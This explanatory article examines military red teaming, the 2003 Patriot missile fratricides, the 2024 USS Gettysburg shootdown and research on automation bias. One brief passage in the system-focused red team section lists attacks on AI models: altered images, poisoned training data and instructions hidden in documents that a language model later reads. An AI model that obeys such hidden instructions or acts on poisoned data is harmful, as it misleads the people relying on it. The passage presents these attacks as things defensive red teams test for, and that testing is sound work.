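# AI-assisted military decision failures that plan reviews and system tests both miss

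## The two kinds of military red team and what each examines

Military staffs and weapon crews now make many decisions with the help of software. Much of it is decision-support software, which sorts, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. For example, an air-defence system may label a radar track as hostile, or a targeting tool may rank buildings by priority. A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out. This arrangement can fail even when the plan is sound and the machine is secure, because the people using the machine may still decide wrongly if they accept bad advice or have no time to check it. In a well-known example, Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

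A military red team challenges its own side's plans or attacks its own side's systems to expose weaknesses before an enemy does. Plan-focused red teams examine the assumptions, biases and blind spots in a staff's reasoning, while system-focused red teams attack hardware, software, networks or AI models to find technical weaknesses.

Both kinds of military red team fit the definition in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense. The board defined a red team as a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes or assumptions. It included devil's advocates, who criticise a strategy or propose alternatives to it; surrogate adversaries, who might play the enemy in an exercise or try to break into a computer system; and advisory boards of experienced outsiders.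 One of its examples was a Navy programme that had worked since the early 1970s from physical principles to examine how an enemy could feasibly threaten American missile submarines. Another was a 1998 committee under Donald Rumsfeld, which used the same data as the intelligence agencies but reached different conclusions about the ballistic missile threat. The board's chairman called the Pentagon's overall record with red teams "mixed at best".

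### Plan-focused red teams

Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, sorts the errors that these teams look for into three failure pathways. Alexandra Gerber is a RAND researcher who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012–2013. The first pathway is bias, as when planners unconsciously assume that the adversary will behave as they would, or that the outcome they want is the likely one. The second is blind spots, which come from the way organisations divide up their work, so a planner may not see how logistics, allies, civilians or politics could shape the fighting. The third, which Gerber considers the most dangerous, is unevaluated assumptions, meaning uncertain claims that a whole plan depends on but that rest on weak evidence, weak argument or both. Gerber thinks AI planning tools can contribute to all three, since a model may carry biases from its training data, work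 in ways the staff cannot see and produce confident output from premises that nobody has validated.

The methods for catching such errors come largely from intelligence analysis and psychology. The *Red Team Handbook* of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the US Army's former red team school, describes several dozen, and three of them are fairly representative.

A key assumptions check starts with someone writing the staff's current judgement where everyone can see it. The group then lists every premise, stated or unstated, that must hold for the judgement to stand. For each premise, they ask why it must be true, whether it holds under all conditions, whether it could have been true once but be false now, and what happens to the plan if it is wrong. They then keep only the premises the plan cannot do without. If it is still unclear where to begin, the group numbers the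 assumptions, draws lines between those that depend on one another and starts with the one with the most lines.

Devil's advocacy is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of reaching a conclusion early and then favouring evidence that fits it. The red team states the opposite of the accepted position and builds the best case it can for that opposing view. It reviews the evidence the staff already had, especially what they ignored, and then looks for new evidence. It examines the original position last, looking for faulty or missing reasons.

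The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, which the handbook recommends just before a staff wargames its options. Participants must know the plan and assume that it has failed. Each person spends several minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. A facilitator then collects the reasons one at a time from around the room, and nobody may criticise or filter them, even by rolling their eyes. The group assigns each cause of failure to an owner, who must propose a change to the plan. Because everyone has been asked to explain why the plan failed, a junior officer can voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

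Gerber gives two examples of what such work can find. In 2013, Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces would keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions, and both proved wrong. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad held on until December 2024. The planners had acknowledged the alternatives but did little with them, because they were not ordered to write contingency plans or required to show the alternatives to decision-makers. The Defense Science Board had warned a decade earlier that red teams too far removed from decisions end up with little influence. Gerber proposes requiring commanders to hear the red team's findings and planners to record why they set any finding aside.

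Official guidance stresses the independence of these teams. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, *Command Red Team*, in May 2016. As summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the note is non-binding and tasks a command's red team with challenging assumptions, countering groupthink (a group's drift towards agreement without scrutiny) and guarding against complacency. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the intelligence staff in organisation, location and thinking, and sending their products through different approval chains even when both work on the same problem.

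Red teaming is easy to confuse with red cells and wargames. A red team tests its own organisation's thinking. A red cell, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses the term, takes on the viewpoint of an adversary or another key party, and may play that role in a wargame. Wargames test a plan against what the enemy might do, but Gerber points out that a plan can do well in a wargame while resting on false assumptions about partner forces or supplies.

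### The Army's red team school and what remains

The Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004, though the school's handbook gives the year as 2005. The Army was responding to the war in Iraq, where planners had overestimated the local security forces and failed to foresee how purging members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party would feed an insurgency. The school taught officers from all the services, and some from allied countries, to recognise bias and challenge assumptions. Bryce Hoffman, a business author who took its three-month course in 2015, writes in Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020) that the Army chose the uninformative name as cover.

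Hoffman also published the statement by the school's director, Mark French, announcing its closure. The Army would stop funding the school from 1 October 2021 and spend its $2.5 million on other priorities. The Marine Corps had closed its own red team school a couple of years before. Hoffman blames the Trump administration's budget choices and its dislike of dissent, but he sells red team training, and the political charge is his opinion. Army Times' *Shuttering Asymmetric Warfare Group and Red Team is the wrong direction* (2020) attributes the closure to the Army's shift from counterinsurgency to large-scale war against near-peer enemies. That explanation seems better, since the Army was closing two other bodies associated with Iraq and Afghanistan at the same time.

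No designated successor took over the teaching. Lex Oren, an Army Reserve officer, writes in *Maximize Your Returns* (2026) that red team instruction continues for specific cyber operations and within US Special Operations Command, but that conventional Army officers get none in their professional education. Oren reports that a September 2024 query of the Army's personnel structure showed 235 positions for certified red team members across the active Army, National Guard and Reserve. The number is probably lower now, because the Army removed the designated red team posts from its divisions in September 2025. Garri Hendell notes the removal in The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*, but thinks the practice may survive informally in some units.

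Oren also finds that the remaining teams are mostly in intelligence sections, where Joint Doctrine Note 1-16 advised against putting them, and that their members usually lack red team training. Gerber reports that many of the larger commands kept their red cells but gave up the standing teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning. The Navy, however, is building an organisation for that purpose, called Navy Red Enterprise.

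The UK Ministry of Defence has also changed its approach, for different reasons. It concluded that formal red teams take time to assemble and staffs often lack the resources for one. Its 2021 handbook therefore concentrates on a "red team mindset", a set of quick techniques that individuals can apply to everyday problems, while formal teams are reserved for complex problems that allow more time.

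### System-focused red teams

*DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the Department of Defense's Instruction 8585.01, sets the rules for cyber red teams and took effect in January 2024. The National Security Agency certifies that a team can imitate an adversary with little risk to the networks it enters, and US Cyber Command then accredits the team to operate across the department's networks. Plan-focused teams have no comparable rules, and their joint guidance is only advisory.

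A certified team works in three roles. As an acquisition tester, it attacks a system that the military is still buying or developing, sometimes working openly with the system's owners. As an operational vulnerability assessor, it attacks live networks, and only a few insiders know what it is doing. As the cyber opposing force in an exercise, it imitates a particular enemy at a pace that suits the units in training and disrupts their operations if the exercise controllers allow it. It also gives the units feedback on their performance.

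Much of this resembles a commercial penetration test, in which testers with permission try to break into a system and list the weaknesses they find. A red team usually has a narrower aim, which is to reach an objective that a real enemy would want, but its scope is wider because it can use any route to get there.

A typical engagement under the instruction goes roughly as follows:

1. A unit, test agency or programme office asks for a team. It can book one directly unless the work might overlap with the tasks of Cyber Command's own forces, in which case the request goes to Cyber Command. An official responsible for the network authorises access for that particular event.
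2. The parties settle the rules of engagement and appoint trusted agents, insiders who know about the operation and can help tell it apart from a real attack. These agents sign non-disclosure agreements. Without permission they may not reveal the team's targets, its internet addresses or the time it will start.
3. The team attacks. On a computer network it would normally gain a foothold, map the other machines within reach and hunt for stored passwords that open them.
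4. When the activity ends, the team reports to the organisation that asked for it. The report describes in detail the vulnerabilities it identified, the exploits and methods it used and any effects it achieved on the mission.
5. The organisation draws up a plan stating how and when it will correct each problem, and sends the assessment to the department's chief information security officer and cyber defenders, who check the repairs. It also resets the network and destroys technical notes that list the team's addresses and signatures, presumably so that defenders cannot recognise the team next time.

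Commanders care more about the mission effects than about the flaws. A list of unpatched servers means little to most of them, but they find it hard to ignore a demonstration that an intruder could have delayed a resupply order.

AI models are a newer target for red teams. An attacker might alter an image slightly so that a model misidentifies the vehicle in it, insert corrupted examples into the training data, or hide instructions in a document that a language model will later read. A red team tries the same attacks and records which inputs make the model fail, and how often. Instruction 8585.01 lists technologies for cyber red teams, including radio links, control systems and weapon systems. AI models are not on the list, but a model running on a defence network seems to fall under the instruction's general references to systems.

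The table sets the two kinds of team side by side. The findings in its last row are invented illustrations.

| | Plan-focused red team | System-focused red team |
|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | The reasoning behind a plan | Hardware, software, networks or AI models |
| Evidence used | Planning documents, intelligence, the staff's stated and unstated assumptions | Results of attempted attacks: working exploits, access gained, effects on the mission |
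| People present | Red team members and planners; sometimes the commander | Red team operators with system owners or trusted agents; network defenders, often unaware; in exercises, the units in training |
| Typical finding | "The plan fails if partner forces cannot hold the capital, and the evidence that they can is weak." | "A stolen password gives an intruder access to the server that handles supply orders." |

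## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main surface-to-air missile system. The Army first fielded it in 1984, and Raytheon is the prime contractor. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen, and the pilot of another American jet attacked a battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. All three incidents were fratricide, meaning mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. Official investigators documented the two shootdowns fairly fully and the attack on the battery in much less detail.

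### How a battery classified and engaged a target

When a battery's radar detects an object, the computer starts a track, which is a running record of the object's position and movement. It then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other type by comparing its speed, height and course with stored criteria. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to reply.

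The operators see the computer's classification as a symbol on a radar screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes, which determine what the operators have to do next. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and other air-defence systems for more than 35 years when he wrote this account.

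Patriot's designers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an older system that the United States built to destroy incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Hawley mainly criticizes the mode for being nearly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. The Army first told units not to use it. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army was very pleased with the results. By 2002, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). One good reason for this was that a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to work through each step of an engagement by hand.

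Patriot's assigned task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

### The RAF Tornado, 23 March

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the loss of the aircraft. ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning local time. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, as the aircraft began its descent, and killed the pilot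 and navigator instantly.

The system showed the wrong symbol because its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Engineers had based them on the many such missiles available around the world, and a jet descending to land fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Identification failed at both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's IFF had passed a ground check before take-off, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. At the battery, the Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.

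The battery's communications suite was also still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry believed that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The poor communications may also explain why the battery had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes.

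The crew followed their rules of engagement. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats more than Iraqi ones or false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command's announcement attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, but the RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army used it.

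### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

Accounts differ on what the battery was doing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising them, but this is a brief item on a military news site and should carry little weight. The Defense Science Board, which later reviewed the incident, described it only as an American aircraft firing on a battery that the pilot took for an enemy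 one. The board did not report how the computer had classified the F-16, whether the jet answered an IFF query, or whether the battery could have contacted the air controllers.

The pilot's reaction is easier to explain. Pilots over Iraq had good reason to fear a ground radar, whoever owned it, and this one had little time to find out whose it was. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on other allied aircrews, who had to release chaff, manoeuvre hard and call the airborne controllers to get Patriot batteries to break their radar lock.

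### The Navy F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Some units kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C over central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, when two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre. According to Central Command's findings, reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the targeted battery to launch status, and two interceptors then launched, killing White. The investigators also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, though the published summary gave no details.

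According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready had the same effect as ordering it to fire. The director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it in the rush.

According to Hawley, there was no ballistic missile. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, and the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, homed in on White's jet instead. Central Command said the batteries had misidentified the aircraft. The two accounts may be compatible. The political scientist Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could generate "ghost tracks" of missiles. If that happened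 here, the second battery's report was much weaker confirmation than it must have seemed, because both reports could have had the same cause. An IFF reply from White's jet would probably not have helped, since the operators were looking at the track of an apparent missile, and missiles have no transponder. The communication links carried the order, but the people involved did not share an understanding of what it would do.

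An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, had by then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign. Approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, but no more arrived.

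### The findings of the later reviews

The Defense Science Board (2005) considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, almost certainly stopping eight and probably the ninth.

The board attributed the fratricides to three shortfalls:

- **Identification.** Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly. It had done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered enough support for a lasting fix.
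- **Shared awareness.** Patriot, the airborne radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis air-defence system could not reliably exchange tracks or work out when two of them were looking at the same object. A battery's closest link was to its own battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that was weak.
- **A mismatch with the actual war.** Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack. Operation was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. In 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, against nine ballistic missile engagements.

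Friendly aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot fire units deployed, batteries may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could be expected to produce a few shootdowns. The board wanted the military to fix Mode 4, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft and give operators more control.

An Army Research Laboratory team that included Hawley had reached similar conclusions. Major General Michael Vane, then chief of air defence artillery, asked for the team's study in early 2004. He worried about crews' vigilance and wanted to know how to establish it at the right moment, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team read documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched Patriot training and operations. Hawley summarises the results in *Not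 by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

The team recommended that the Army rethink its automation to give operators effective control of engagements, and that it build more capable crews by re-examining how much expertise Patriot requires. The team used "expertise" to mean the ability to think critically about an unfamiliar situation, which takes years of practice. The Army's training emphasised rote drills, and its personnel system moved soldiers on before they became proficient.

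Hawley's best-known conclusion follows from the second recommendation. He argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If the crew cannot tell a good classification from a bad one, their power to refuse provides no check, even though having a human in the loop satisfies the regulations.

The Army acted on parts of this. Engineers replaced the standby workaround with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to query the system's classifications. A demonstration of training based on deliberate practice went well, but the Army did little to adopt it. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

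### Were the crews poorly trained?

Hawley argues that crews over-trusted a system they did not understand well enough to supervise. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The F/A-18 case strongly supports his explanation, because a director who understood the operating modes well would have known what "ready" meant.

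The Tornado case is less clear-cut. The RAF inquiry described the crew as fully trained, so if they were undertrained, it was by Hawley's standard, not the Army's. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. The inquiry's finding about delay suggests he is too pessimistic, because a crew who had practised with false alarms might have held fire a little longer. Still, waiting would have looked very dangerous to the crew, because the screen showed a missile heading towards them and nothing else available to them contradicted it.

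Hawley's team traced the crews' shortcomings to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and he does not put most of the blame on the crews. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. He also doubts that any amount of training can make people reliable at watching a machine for hours and stepping in at the right second. If he is right, better training would help but would not be enough.

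### Did Army policy make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put more weight on organisational policy. They compare Patriot with Aegis, which has much the same functions, including identifying tracks and firing without human input. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews to trust the system. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode, and warned them in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

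The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were in automatic mode because Army policy favoured it, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired quickly because the Army had taught them to. However, Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, which does not match Hawley's account of the F/A-18. It could describe the Tornado, since the RAF inquiry wrote that the crew launched the missile, but the summary does not specify the mode. If a person did authorise that shot, the crew's habit of trusting the system mattered more than its default setting.

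The Navy's record also shows that favouring human judgement does not remove the danger. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first Aegis ships, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Aegis's altitude data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported it as descending, like an attacking warplane. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to people under extreme stress misinterpreting correct data. Ding points to the display, which had no indicator of whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so sailors in the middle of a battle had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

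A more recent case is a better test because it closely resembles the Tornado shootdown. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind Yemen's Houthi forces were firing at the ships. Both airmen in that jet ejected before the missile hit and survived. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

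Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation. People aboard Gettysburg thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew also believed that IFF and Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, were working properly. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

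The investigators held the ship's commanding officer responsible. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes their finding that the decision to shoot was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available", though they accepted that earlier events, some beyond the captain's control, had left him with a poor picture of the situation. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was faulty. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and it took no part in planning that day's mission. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown partly to a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, roughly sailors speaking up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake.

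So the Navy made much the same error, even though it preferred human decisions and had warned its sailors about faulty IFF decades before. The 1991 manual may help explain why. It told crews who could not get the correct IFF response to send aircraft to look at the contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short, which was the same conclusion that Patriot's classification rules led to.

The Gettysburg case weakens the contrast between the Army and the Navy more than it weakens the general idea that organisations shape these errors. Training apart from the strike group and failing to pass on reports of broken equipment are also organisational failures. The Navy's approach may still cause fewer fratricides. Kahn and colleagues compare policies and a few accidents, but settling the question would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system had tracked safely.

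### Did the Army buy the software badly?

Ding looks further back, to how the military acquires software. Under the traditional "waterfall" process, a contractor moves in order through requirements, design, development and testing, and the soldiers who will use the system have little say until near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this leads to confusing interfaces and undiscovered hazards, and leaves known hazards in place because removing them would be too expensive.

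The Tornado shootdown is probably Ding's best evidence. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the problem or added it to operators' training. The F/A-18 case also supports his theory. Units put launchers on standby because the automatic mode gave operators no convenient way to consent to a shot, and Weapon Safe provided one only after White's death. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks fit his theory less well, since developers might not have foreseen that kind of interaction between radars.

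The Gettysburg shootdown partly fits this pattern. A Navy officer told reporters that the software problem affecting IFF existed across the fleet, not only on cruisers. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, some of which it apparently addressed only because of the loss.

But much of what went wrong in 2003 had little to do with buying software. Better procurement would not have delivered the battery's communications equipment on time or loaded its Mode 1 codes. According to the Defense Science Board, people had repeatedly seen the faults in Mode 4 but lacked the resolve to fix them. The cause seems to have been priorities as much as feedback reaching developers too late.

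The three explanations conflict mainly over what the military should fix first. Hawley also blames the waterfall process, and Ding relies heavily on him. On the available evidence, design and procurement left the crews few chances to catch an error, and Army policy and training made them less likely to take those chances. A consent step in the software would probably have been enough by itself to save the F/A-18. Tighter criteria, a working transponder or a short delay might each have saved the Tornado, but the Patriot crew controlled only the delay.

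### What carries over to systems that learn from data

Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by rules that engineers had written, so the RAF inquiry could find the rule that the Tornado had met and explain how to improve it. A system trained on examples learns its own way to distinguish missiles from aircraft, and investigators may be unable to find a comparable rule. Developers can retrain it, but the errors may then occur in different situations, and experience with the old version may mislead the crew.

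Patriot's record also doesn't show how often a learned classifier would be wrong. A classifier trained on enough landing jets might have classified the Tornado correctly when Patriot's broad written criteria did not. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle" because they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Learned systems can have the same weakness for a different reason, which is that they can fail on objects unlike their training examples.

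The crew's situation is much more directly relevant to military AI. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, based on a symbol and a silent transponder, with no wider picture of the airspace. A more sophisticated method of producing the symbol would not have given them the information they lacked. Ding makes a similar point about procurement, noting that military AI will also be software that contractors develop for people they may seldom consult.

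Training operators could be harder with a learned system, however. Once investigators knew which flight profile had led Patriot to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, instructors could show that profile to every new operator. With a learned system, instructors may know that it sometimes makes the same mistake but be unable to tell a crew which aircraft to watch for.

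## Automation bias: following the machine instead of the evidence

The standard definition of automation bias comes from psychologists who studied pilots for NASA in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, in this case accepting the machine's output without checking whether it is right.

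Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. For example, an operator might authorise a shot because an air-defence system labels a track hostile, without checking the flight schedule on the next screen, which lists a friendly transport on that route at that time. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an operator waiting for an alarm might do nothing about a low-flying cruise missile because the software raises none, even though the radar display shows the missile closing on the base.

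Both operators could have found the error with information they already had. If automation bias means following the machine instead of the evidence, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is a doubtful case, because it had almost nothing to check the symbol against.

### Related errors and reasonable deference

Complacency is reduced monitoring. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. Complacency often produces omission errors, since an operator who has stopped watching sees only what the machine flags. But automation bias does not require a lapse of attention, because even an alert operator can accept a recommendation without checking it.

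Plan-focused red teams look for confirmation bias and groupthink, which have different causes from automation bias. An operator with automation bias may have had no opinion to confirm before seeing the machine's output, and may be working alone.

The hardest distinction is between automation bias and sensible reliance on a machine that performs better than its operator. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots are right to rely heavily on the computer, though they still watch the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft.

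### A tool that is right 99 times in 100

An operator who follows a tool that is right 99 times in 100 does not show automation bias merely because the tool is wrong on one occasion.

Suppose the tool classifies 99% of tracks correctly as friendly or hostile, the operator working alone classifies 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 tracks they will disagree on 108. The tool will be right in 99 of those cases and the operator in nine. An operator who always defers to the tool will therefore be right in about 11 of every 12 disagreements, which makes deferring a good policy even though it will occasionally lead to a wrong shot.

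Several other facts could change that verdict. One is the tool's reliability in cases like this one, because 99% is an average. The tool might be right only half the time about damaged aircraft flying without transponders. If the operator is right 90% of the time about such aircraft, the operator will be right in nine out of ten disagreements, and deferring to the tool becomes a bad policy.

Whether it was reasonable to follow the machine depends partly on what other evidence the operator had, how long it would have taken to consult, and what was at stake. An operator who could have read a reliable flight schedule in two seconds had less reason to skip the check than one who would have had to telephone another headquarters. Checking every recommendation to catch one error in 100 may waste time when sorting supply requests, but it is clearly worthwhile before shooting at what may be an airliner,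 unless the delay is itself likely to be deadly.

The operator's catch rate, the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that they reject, helps show whether a single miss is part of a pattern. An operator who catches 25 of 30 errors but misses this one has made an ordinary mistake, while one who catches none of the 30, with contrary evidence on the screen each time, is not really checking.

Researchers define automation bias differently. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define it as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability warrants. By that standard, someone who never checks an excellent tool may not be biased. Under Mosier and Skitka's definition, which concerns how the person reached the decision, they still could be. A fair compromise is to call a failure to check bias when contrary evidence was available, there was time to look for it and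 the stakes justified looking.

### The flight-simulator experiments

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

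The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Since both groups faced the same events, the difference is good evidence that the aid caused the omissions. On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

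Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Great confidence in the aid does not explain why they followed it, since they estimated its accuracy at about 82% when it was actually 94%.

Skitka wanted to know whether people who make commission errors fail to look at the contrary evidence or see it and discount it. In a follow-up study, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. They showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was described as more reliable. A similar study about a car's warning system also found no overall preference.

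This suggests that the students in the simulator had mostly not looked at the contrary evidence. However, the follow-up studies showed both sources to people who had no joystick to operate and no time limit. An operator under pressure might see the contrary evidence and still give it too little weight.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias on a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft, with some identifying features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were also told that this source was either extensively tested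 and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would overestimate their understanding. The results fitted this prediction. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

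These rates are weak evidence of bias, though, because they combine changes from right to wrong with changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. It therefore seems fairly sensible that people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

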